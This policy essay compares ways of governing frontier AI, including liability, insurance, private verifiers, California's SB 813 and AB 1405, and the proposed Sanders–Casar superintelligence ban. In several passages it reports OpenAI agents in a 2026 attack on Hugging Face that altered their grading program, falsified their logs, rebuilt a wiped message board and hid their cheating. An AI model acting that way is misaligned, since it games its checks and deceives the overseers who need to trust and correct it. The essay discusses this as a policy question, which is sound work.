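Someone can distrust AI developers and still think a government agency should not write detailed rules for them. Some legal scholars and policy writers would rather rely on people who lose money or customers when they misjudge a risk. A court can make a developer pay for the harm it causes, an insurer can charge a careless developer more, and private verifiers can compete to check developers' safety. Supporters hope these arrangements would use knowledge officials lack and adjust faster than a statute can.

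### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets an injured person sue for damages. It could make developers liable only for harm caused by their carelessness (negligence) or for any harm they cause, however careful they were (strict liability).

The law already applies strict liability to some activities. Someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand, or who sets off an explosion that hits a neighbour with rubble, must pay even if they took every reasonable precaution. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for treating frontier AI development much like these "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks for other people no matter how carefully they are done.

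Strict liability suits a new technology because a court doesn't have to decide what a careful developer would have done. The developer, which knows the most about its model, decides which precautions are worth their cost. It also pays for any harm that still occurs, which a safety rule alone wouldn't require. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) therefore rejects the view of van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

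However, strict liability can make a developer too cautious, because the developer pays for all the harm but doesn't collect all the benefit. In an earlier example, releasing a model was worth $12 billion to society and $3 billion to its developer. If the chance of a $200 billion disaster were 2%, the expected harm would be $4 billion. Society would gain $8 billion on average from the release, but a developer that had to cover the whole loss would hold the model back. Under a negligence rule, it would release the model if it expected courts to find that it had taken proper care.

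Dean Ball objects more broadly to making developers liable for what their customers do. Ball wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* while he was a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813. He compares AI with electricity and the telephone network. A power company can be liable if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but nobody sues it because a criminal used electricity. Ball thinks that because intelligence contributes to almost everything people do, a developer could foresee almost any misuse, and liability for all of it would have no clear limit.

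The comparison is weaker than it looks because a power company can't tell what a customer does with its electricity, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse some requests and can monitor how customers use it. Ball also acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the United States. Their history supports replacing liability with regulation more than it supports having neither.

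Ball's practical objections are stronger. He reports that, by most estimates, only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI might also set the first safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach them. And plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus and harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it had done little to cause the harm.

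Ball and Weil disagree much less about accidents that begin inside a company. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if a model escaped from a test and started defrauding people. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an accident of roughly this kind, so even Ball, a fairly strong critic of liability, would leave it to the courts.

### Proving causation

A victim who can't prove which model contributed to her injury will lose under either rule. California's AB 316 prohibits defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* says this defence was always legally questionable, so the law may change little in practice, and it doesn't help a victim trace her injury to a particular model.

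A legislature could make causation easier to prove by requiring developers to keep records of suspicious requests and notify the victims of break-ins. These would still be regulatory duties, although no official would have to judge whether a model was safe. They wouldn't help when an attacker had used stolen or published weights. Causation is therefore a smaller problem for accidents on a developer's own computers than for deliberate misuse, and the case for relying on liability is stronger for those accidents.

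### Punitive damages for near-misses

The most ambitious liability proposal tries to solve the judgment-proof problem. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes whose victims nobody could compensate. He therefore proposes that when a smaller accident occurs, courts charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation.

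The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the expected cost of the catastrophe that the developer risked, by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do.
2. Estimate how likely the same conduct was to cause a smaller accident for which the developer could pay.
3. Divide the first figure by the second, and add the result to the compensation for the smaller accident.

Suppose a careless release has a 10% chance of causing a $200 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $20 million from the accident and $200 million from the catastrophe. A company that can lose at most $10 billion expects to pay only $21 million under ordinary liability, because bankruptcy limits its payment for the catastrophe. If a court added $2 billion in punitive damages ($200 million ÷ 10%) whenever the smaller accident happened, the company would expect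 to pay another $200 million and would have a much better reason to be careful.

This works only if near-misses are common enough. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1% instead of 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $20 billion, which the company couldn't pay. The proposal is therefore least effective against catastrophes that happen with little warning.

A court would also need to estimate the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well. If the plaintiff's expert put it at 0.1% and the developer's at 0.01%, their figures for the award would differ by $18 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards well above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is ten times the compensation.

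In an online discussion of his proposal, Weil conceded that liability could also give companies strong incentives to eliminate smaller accidents, or "warning shots", while doing little to reduce the risk of catastrophe. For instance, a company could block its agents from the websites they had attacked without making the agents any easier to control. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of further reducing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible, but a judge or jury would have to settle a technical question on which safety researchers may disagree.

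Large punitive damages would also make companies more tempted to hide near-misses. A company facing a $2 billion penalty has a strong reason to settle quietly with the victim. Weil's proposal would work much better alongside mandatory incident reporting that defines incidents more broadly than the state laws do.

### How insurance could make developers safer

An insurer that must pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The insurer can charge a lower premium to a developer with better safeguards, inspect the developer's security, or refuse to cover a model that nobody outside the company has tested. It can also make the developer pay the first part of any loss. Some insurers finance safety research, and some lobby for stricter regulation of the activities they insure, which could give the public a well-funded ally against developers' lobbying.

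But insurance also causes moral hazard, which means a company takes less care when someone else will pay for its mistakes. Whether insurance makes an industry safer depends on which effect is larger. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds examples of both. Insurers have enforced private safety codes and audited how companies manage risk, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to meet requirements only on paper or hide information. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the market he wants to create, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

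Trout thinks insurers can do the most about catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to prevent them and people tend to underestimate rare disasters. The problem is worse in frontier AI because companies are racing for market share, founders are overconfident, and some of the benefits of safety research go to competitors that didn't pay for it.

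A developer may not buy the insurance that would make it more careful. Suppose a company with $10 billion to lose faces a 0.5% annual chance of causing a $200 billion disaster. Full insurance would cost at least $1 billion a year (0.5% of $200 billion). Without insurance, the company's own expected loss is only $50 million a year, because it can lose no more than $10 billion. It has no financial reason to pay twenty times as much to cover damages it would never have paid.

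If the law required full cover, the company in the earlier example would take the $100 million precaution it had declined, because doing so would cut a fair premium by $200 million. But the insurer would have to notice the precaution and price it correctly. Car insurers learn from millions of crashes, while an AI insurer would have almost no claims data and would depend on the same immature tests as a regulator.

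Most insurance policies also exclude the largest disasters. Ball describes how, by the 1980s, uncertainty about American tort law had left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and even day-care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. If a government required AI developers to buy cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier development.

### A mutual insurer for AI catastrophes

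Trout proposes a narrow mandate that would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a single specialized insurer. He prefers this to a broad, shallow mandate, which would require modest cover for many kinds of harm. He would also bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself, because a developer that pays its own subsidiary for cover hasn't transferred the risk.

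Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. Each developer would then help pay for disasters caused by its rivals, so it would want the mutual to inspect those rivals thoroughly. Developers also share a reputation that one serious accident could ruin, as Three Mile Island ruined the nuclear industry's. If the mutual were the only insurer, it wouldn't have to underprice risks to attract customers, and it could spread the cost of expert inspectors over the whole industry.

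Trout also finds that this kind of insurance works best when the law channels liability, which means making one party, such as the developer, responsible for a certain type of harm, whoever else contributed to it. Victims then know whom to sue, and the insurer knows whose conduct to inspect. However, a business that used the model recklessly might escape responsibility. The developer could partly correct this through its contracts with customers, but those contracts wouldn't bind someone who stole the model.

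The first of the mutual's three serious weaknesses is that it would start with far too little money. If five developers each paid $1 billion a year, it would take about 40 years to collect $200 billion, and the disaster could come in the third year. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by combining private insurance with payments from all reactor operators after an accident, and by limiting the industry's total liability. A limit makes the risk insurable, but the public bears any losses above it, which partly restores the problem that insurance was meant to solve.

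The mutual could also exclude competitors. If its members refused to cover a new developer or charged it an excessive premium, the newcomer couldn't legally operate. A government would have to supervise these decisions to avoid giving the largest developers something very close to a licensing power. Insurance also has a limit, since no insurer could pay for human extinction or a global collapse, and there might be no one left to make a claim.

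Weil's more recent framework, as described in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), combines strict liability with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, and reserves punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. This is more complete than liability or insurance alone. But someone still has to measure those capabilities before deciding how much insurance to require. A court can do that only after an accident, so an agency or an approved private tester would have to do it.

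### Regulatory markets and Ball's framework

A private auditor can examine a model before anyone is harmed. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to choose a licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and quality, and might invent better methods of supervision, including ones that use AI.

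Ball borrowed much of this idea but made participation voluntary. Under his framework, a public commission would license private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own safety standards and conduct annual audits of the developers that chose it. Certified developers would receive a "safe harbour" from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

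The safe harbour wouldn't protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, or claims under other statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws. Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or certification could create only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut.

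Ball's main incentive, the safe harbour, conflicts with Weil's proposal. Weil needs lawsuits over moderately harmful accidents because courts would use them to charge developers for catastrophic risk. The safe harbour would block many of those lawsuits. Even the version with a $500 million threshold would block a suit over the $200 million accident in the earlier example if a customer had caused it. A legislature that wanted both would have to exclude accidents that could have been catastrophic from the safe harbour and decide in advance how courts should identify them.

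### Verifiers who compete by being lenient

Credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis show how competition between private verifiers can go wrong. Banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, so a strict agency risked losing business to a more generous one. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities built from risky home loans, then had to downgrade large numbers of them when borrowers stopped paying. Investors might have punished the careless agencies sooner, but regulations encouraged many investors to hold highly rated securities, and for those investors having the rating could matter more than its accuracy.

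A developer that sought certification mainly for the legal protection would be in a similar position. Ball anticipates this "race to the bottom". His commission could revoke a negligent verifier's licence, and every developer that verifier had certified would then lose its safe harbour. Developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients.

The threat of losing the safe harbour may be too weak to deter developers from choosing lenient verifiers when disasters are rare. Suppose a lenient verifier saved a developer $50 million a year and losing the safe harbour would cost it $2 billion. The developer would gain by choosing that verifier unless the annual chance of revocation exceeded 2.5%. A commission that waited for a catastrophe would probably revoke licences far less often than that. It might also hesitate to punish a verifier whose clients included most of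 the industry, since revocation would expose careful developers to liability along with careless ones.

The commission would therefore have to find bad verifiers before a disaster, which is difficult to do by measuring outcomes. Ball suggests that lawmakers could eventually judge verifiers by the number of incidents that cause injury or property damage. That makes sense for fraud or ordinary cyberattacks. But if a verifier's poor work raised the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.5%, its clients would still avoid catastrophe in 99.5% of years, and its record would look just like a good verifier's. To tell the two apart, the commission would need its own experts to repeat some of the verifiers' tests.

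Verifiers could also be paid differently. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes Anthropic's suggestion that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on one developer. If a public body also assigned evaluators to developers, evaluators could no longer win customers by being lenient, but they also couldn't win them by lowering costs or improving their methods. To preserve those incentives, the public body would have to reward such improvements itself, so the government would do much of the judging that Hadfield, Clark and Ball wanted to leave to the market.

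### What California enacted

SB 813 began close to Ball's framework but lost its central incentive on the way to becoming law. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application that a designated private organization had certified. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the bill as a voluntary alternative to heavy-handed regulation. By May, certification created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

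The version of the bill described in a January 2026 Senate floor analysis included no liability protection. TechNet, an industry group, then complained that the bill lacked clear incentives, and the Consumer Attorneys of California also opposed it. BSA, a software trade association, later welcomed amendments of 24 August 2026 that removed a proposed state commission and the safety standards the state would have developed.

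| Version of SB 813 | Main public role | What a developer would gain |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General designates private certifiers | Civil immunity for harm from certified AI |
| May 2025 | State designates private certifiers | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New commission designates verifiers | No liability protection |
| June 2026 | New commission also writes minimum and advanced standards for audits | No liability protection |
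| Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency sets criteria for verifiers | An audit that a court may consider but that doesn't decide the case |

No safe harbour remained in the signed law. Under the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an audit carried out to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself create liability. Hiring a verifier may therefore improve a developer's defence, but an unfavourable audit could give a plaintiff evidence.

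The law gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can become "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence. Verifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also create procedures for suspending a verifier or ending its designation for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements and poor cybersecurity. Working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency.

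AB 1405 regulates the wider group of people who carry out covered AI audits, which assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must join the state's registry before selling or conducting one. According to the text on CalMatters, they may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had major responsibility for its subject as an employee of the audited company. Their reports must state what they didn't assess and where they lacked information or access, which should make it harder to present a narrow audit as proof of safety.

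The final version is weaker on later employment than an earlier draft, which barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted rule bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Licensed accountants who follow their own professional standards are exempt from some of the requirements, including this employment rule.

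Registration could also favour large auditing firms, because the state may set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost $5 million and only 50 auditors registered, the average fee would have to be $100,000 to cover it. That would be a much greater burden for a small group of specialists in dangerous capabilities than for a global accounting firm.

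The two laws create a qualification and a register, but neither creates much demand for audits. In July 2026 the Assembly committee noted that no bill requiring independent audits of AI had yet become law in California. The annual audit that Illinois will require is probably the strongest source of demand so far.

### How much government would remain

Liability needs the smallest permanent staff, but Weil's version would probably require legislators to change the standard of liability and the rules on punitive damages. It would also work poorly without mandatory records and incident reports. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to developers, which is an advantage if they know best, but a serious weakness if they are careless about a disaster that happens without a near-miss first.

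Compulsory insurance requires more public decisions. Someone has to decide which developers need cover, for which harms and up to what amount, and whether taxpayers will pay for anything above it. The government also has to make sure the insurer has enough money and treats newcomers fairly. An insurance regulator could handle the finances, but it would need technical help to judge whether a premium reflected a model's dangers.

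If private verifiers' main task is to prevent catastrophe, overseeing them may take almost as much government expertise as regulating developers directly. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, argued that no seven commissioners could have enough expertise to evaluate standards for AI in every field from health care to cybersecurity. A commission that dealt only with catastrophic risks from a few developers would have a much easier job, but it would still need people who could recognize a bad test.

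A draft federal bill published in June 2026 by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have CAISI license private verifiers and would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. Besides checking compliance, the verifiers would assess whether a developer had an adequate safety framework and had reduced the risks it detected. CAISI would receive the results, and could discipline the verifiers and refer violations to the Attorney General. Private firms would do most of the inspecting, but an agency would write the rules for them.

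## The case that ordinary regulation is too weak

Regulation usually works by setting a standard. A public agency or private auditor checks whether companies meet it, and those that fall short pay a fine or lose a permit. This works for harms that people can describe in advance, repair afterwards and contain within a country's borders. Some legislators, researchers and employees of AI companies believe that the harms from frontier AI meet none of these conditions. They want governments to ban the most dangerous systems, or at least want someone outside the developer to have the power to stop it.

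### Why inspections and fines might fail

An inspector has to know what to look for, but dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can also interfere with the inspection itself. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on an account by a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly established. According to that account, OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs. After OpenAI wiped their message board, the agents built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting.

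It is harder to write rules for AI abilities that nobody has seen yet than for familiar crimes such as breaking into another company's computers, which can be banned without any foresight about AI. A law can partly cover unknown abilities through a broad duty of care, as SB 1047 would have done, but such a duty gives an inspector little idea of what to check.

Fines also work only if the company and its victims survive. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is one researcher's judgement, and people who see AI as a normal technology would put the figure far lower. If he is even roughly right, only prevention matters, because penalties after the event would be useless. Prevention need not mean a ban, since governments license nuclear reactors even though a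 meltdown is very hard to repair. To justify a ban, its supporters also have to argue that no inspector could tell a safe system from a catastrophic one.

Borders limit any national law. A thief can run stolen model weights in another country, and an AI agent can attack computers anywhere. Still, the EU's AI Act reaches foreign developers that want European customers, and most of the leading developers are American, so a single US statute would cover them. But the EU has little power over a model that a foreign company never sells there.

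Companies often use their most capable models internally first, and may do so long before release. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) counts this among the least governed uses of AI, because most rules take effect when a product reaches the market. The EU imposes some duties during development, but tools that a company never intends to sell are largely outside formal regulation. California's SB 53 covers internal use, but the summaries it requires don't prevent that use.

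Mehta would adapt the rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. He multiplies a model's effective training compute by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can reach. A higher score would bring stricter isolation, more testing and more independent audits. A very capable model in a sealed test environment would score close to zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for reach. The July attack shows why the minimum matters. If a company put a model's reach at 0.01 because it believed the environment was sealed, and the true figure was 0.5, the score would be fifty times too low. Mehta's plan would keep ordinary regulation and repair it, starting with a voluntary pilot that could later become law.

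The remaining worry is that oversight may be too slow. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Suppose a developer takes six months to build each generation of models and an independent review takes two months. The review would end well before the next generation was ready. But if AI-assisted research cut the building time to one month, the developer would build two more generations during the review. Each quarterly summary under SB 53 would then cover three generations, and each annual audit in Illinois would cover twelve.

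Rosenbacke and colleagues call the backlog of unresolved findings "review debt". They want each developer to commit in advance to what reviewers must finish before the next major step. Such a rule would keep the backlog from growing, but it would also slow development to the speed of the reviewers, though better tools might make checking faster. They don't claim that development becomes dangerous as soon as building takes less time than checking, since a review's length doesn't determine its quality.

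### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban anyone in the United States from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI that would surpass people at most intellectual work.

The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems and then put them under a demanding approval regime. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. It would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll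 Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment.

A company that broke the rules could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which would dissolve the company and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties would apply to building a forbidden system even if it hurt no one, so they don't depend on victims who are able to sue. The threat of prison also partly solves the judgment-proof problem, because executives can't use bankruptcy to limit a prison sentence.

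Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would restrict. Employees had already written about the pace of development in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out either very well or very badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, thought the current path would most likely lead to a catastrophe for humanity. They know the technology well, but the views of a few signatories don't show what most of their colleagues believe.

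The bill is very unlikely to become law while Trump is president, since he could veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports his promise to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". He also wants officials to call all AI "super intelligence", so he and Sanders may not mean the same thing. The idea has nevertheless spread among Democrats. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. It would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable technical safeguards.

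### Deciding what to ban

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. An AI system that equalled an ordinary office worker at many tasks could have met the first definition but would probably not meet the second. Neither definition specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, which could shift the date the ban took effect by years.

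A system also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The bill lists some of these as "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's examples are the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

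The bill's effect depends heavily on whether a system with one of these characteristics would be banned or only scrutinized more closely. Casar described the bill as banning such systems, but Stan reports that the official summary treats self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. Existing AI can already deceive people. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating. A ban on every system capable of deception could therefore remove models that millions of people use.

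An earlier federal bill used a narrower definition. As reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it classifies a system as superintelligence only if the system has, or could easily acquire, all of the characteristics on a list. But a developer could lawfully build a system that had all but one of them. When the harm would be irreversible, a definition that is somewhat too broad may be better than one that is too narrow, provided that it leads to a review before anyone faces prison.

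### The power a ban would require

The new department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. To do this, officials would need access to the country's most capable models. Howard's fear that regulation will concentrate power applies more strongly to this proposal than to any of the state laws, because the department could become a target for thieves and for politicians who wanted to control the technology.

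A president could also abuse the process for ending the pause. One hostile to AI companies could prolong it indefinitely by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who wanted to end it quickly could fill the posts with sympathetic officials and approve lax rules. Congress could reduce the danger by setting a date on which the pause would lapse unless legislators renewed it, but then a developer would only have to wait and lobby against renewal.

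Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors of the Sanders–Casar ban for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach is necessary". The ban is also permanent, so if researchers one day learned to build superintelligence safely, Congress would have to pass a new law before anyone could benefit. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, instead want a prohibition that governments would lift only after a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence is safe and controllable, and strong public support, according to a statement quoted in a draft of a separate bill on data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

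### Giving an outsider the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something much smaller than a ban. They want every developer, and anyone who funds, regulates or uses frontier AI, to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organization can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and who is answerable for letting it proceed?
- Who outside the organization checks that decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
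- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

To prevent vague replies, they require each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never tested its power to stop should say so.

A developer could publish such answers next week without anyone's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication at first, partly because it wouldn't require a company to slow down. Next, a contract would place an independent team inside the company. The team could block the company from starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a sealed environment. Finally, a statute would make the arrangement permanent.

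Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving outside evaluators of AI developers escalating powers like a bank supervisor's, and paying them from a fund to which all participating developers contribute. They are responding to Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, for which the company cites bank supervision as a model. They think the plan is weaker than that model. A bank can't stop paying a supervisor who annoys it, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or block a dividend. Anthropic's evaluators could publish their views but couldn't stop anything.

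A contract could give outsiders the power to stop a developer sooner than Congress is likely to, and without creating a powerful department. But a developer that signed one voluntarily could decline to renew it, and might lose ground to rivals that never signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge the competitive problem and accept that only a law would make the arrangement last. In the meantime, publishing who holds this power would reveal the companies where nobody does, but it wouldn't give the power to anyone.

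The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. In a study of 50 older safeguards, including the football referee and the automatic halt on a stock exchange, almost all had begun as one rule that one party adopted alone. However, the examples were hand-picked, and a list of well-known safeguards leaves out small beginnings that came to nothing. Banking also provides a warning. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. An outsider with the power to stop a frontier developer may hesitate in the same way, especially when a halt would cost billions of dollars and the danger is uncertain.

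### An international halt

A national ban isn't enough if the dangerous system could come from any country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a treaty to halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed without risks such as human extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about the loss of control over advanced AI. Under the treaty, people would keep the AI applications that are already safe, so they would mainly give up future progress.

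The Sanders–Casar bill would make a similar agreement a goal of American foreign policy. Campaigners also want parallel national laws, and according to Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on such bans. In Britain, one supporter told fellow lawmakers that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

Countries would accept a halt only if they could detect cheating. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that American and Soviet inspectors gained access to each other's missile sites in 1987, although neither government trusted the other. The largest AI training runs would also be hard to hide, because they need many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. But unlike a missile, which has one purpose, a data centre can be used either to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.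 Inspectors would have to learn how the operator used the chips, which would mean seeing commercial and perhaps military secrets.

Technical progress would also make cheating easier. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take a tenth of that in a little over three years. Governments would then have to lower the treaty's threshold or let the system through. Each reduction would bring more computers under inspection, including many with harmless uses. A halt could slow this process by restricting research into more efficient training, but research is much harder to monitor than chips. Verification is therefore more promising for a temporary halt on very large training runs than for a permanent ban on the underlying knowledge.

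### The race with China

The most common political objection is that restraint at home would let China take the lead. In *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, published by the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) accepts that building superintelligence is risky but considers it riskier to let China build it first. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot".

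If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could pause briefly and still be ahead. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would erase a three-month one. However, the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has no fixed length, and setting up a cabinet department could take much longer than six months. The bill's export controls might slow foreign developers in the meantime, but they could also make China less willing to sign a treaty.

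The objection is strongest for people who mainly fear that a government will use superintelligence to dominate others, because then it matters a great deal who builds it. If the main fear is instead that nobody can control it, an American system could be as deadly as a Chinese one, so winning the race wouldn't protect anyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a pause would lead either to an agreed slowdown, with a 5% risk, or to China building superintelligence first, with a 30% risk. The pause is then safer unless the chance that China goes first exceeds 60%. If someone regards Chinese dominance as a catastrophe in itself and raises the 30% to 80%, the pause is safer only when that chance is below 20%. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous the technology is and still disagree about a pause, because they differ on how likely China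 is to go first or how bad that would be.

China's existing rules weaken the claim that only Western governments restrain their companies. Chinese companies must complete a security assessment and a filing before launching some AI services. But these rules concern public services and forbidden content, so a developer could obey them while secretly building a superintelligent system. The rules show that the government can make AI companies wait for permission, but not that it would halt the most advanced research.

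The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. The agreement gives negotiators a place to propose limits but commits neither country to accept any. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Yet he and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, have said they would support slowing down if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed. Such promises are easy to make while nobody can check whether others have slowed.

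Khanna has called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would be much easier to negotiate than a halt. Each government could learn something about how fast the other was moving even from limited inspections, and would then have less reason to race out of fear alone. If the inspectors found that China was building much larger systems in secret, the case against an American pause would be stronger.

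## Do developers hold back without being made to?

How strict a law needs to be depends partly on how developers behave without one. If they reliably stopped when their models became dangerous, a government might need to require little more than reporting. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work, though no law required it. But Anthropic weakened an earlier promise to pause, and OpenAI has so far fallen short of a promise about outside oversight.

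### Pauses and a cancelled release

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did no reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

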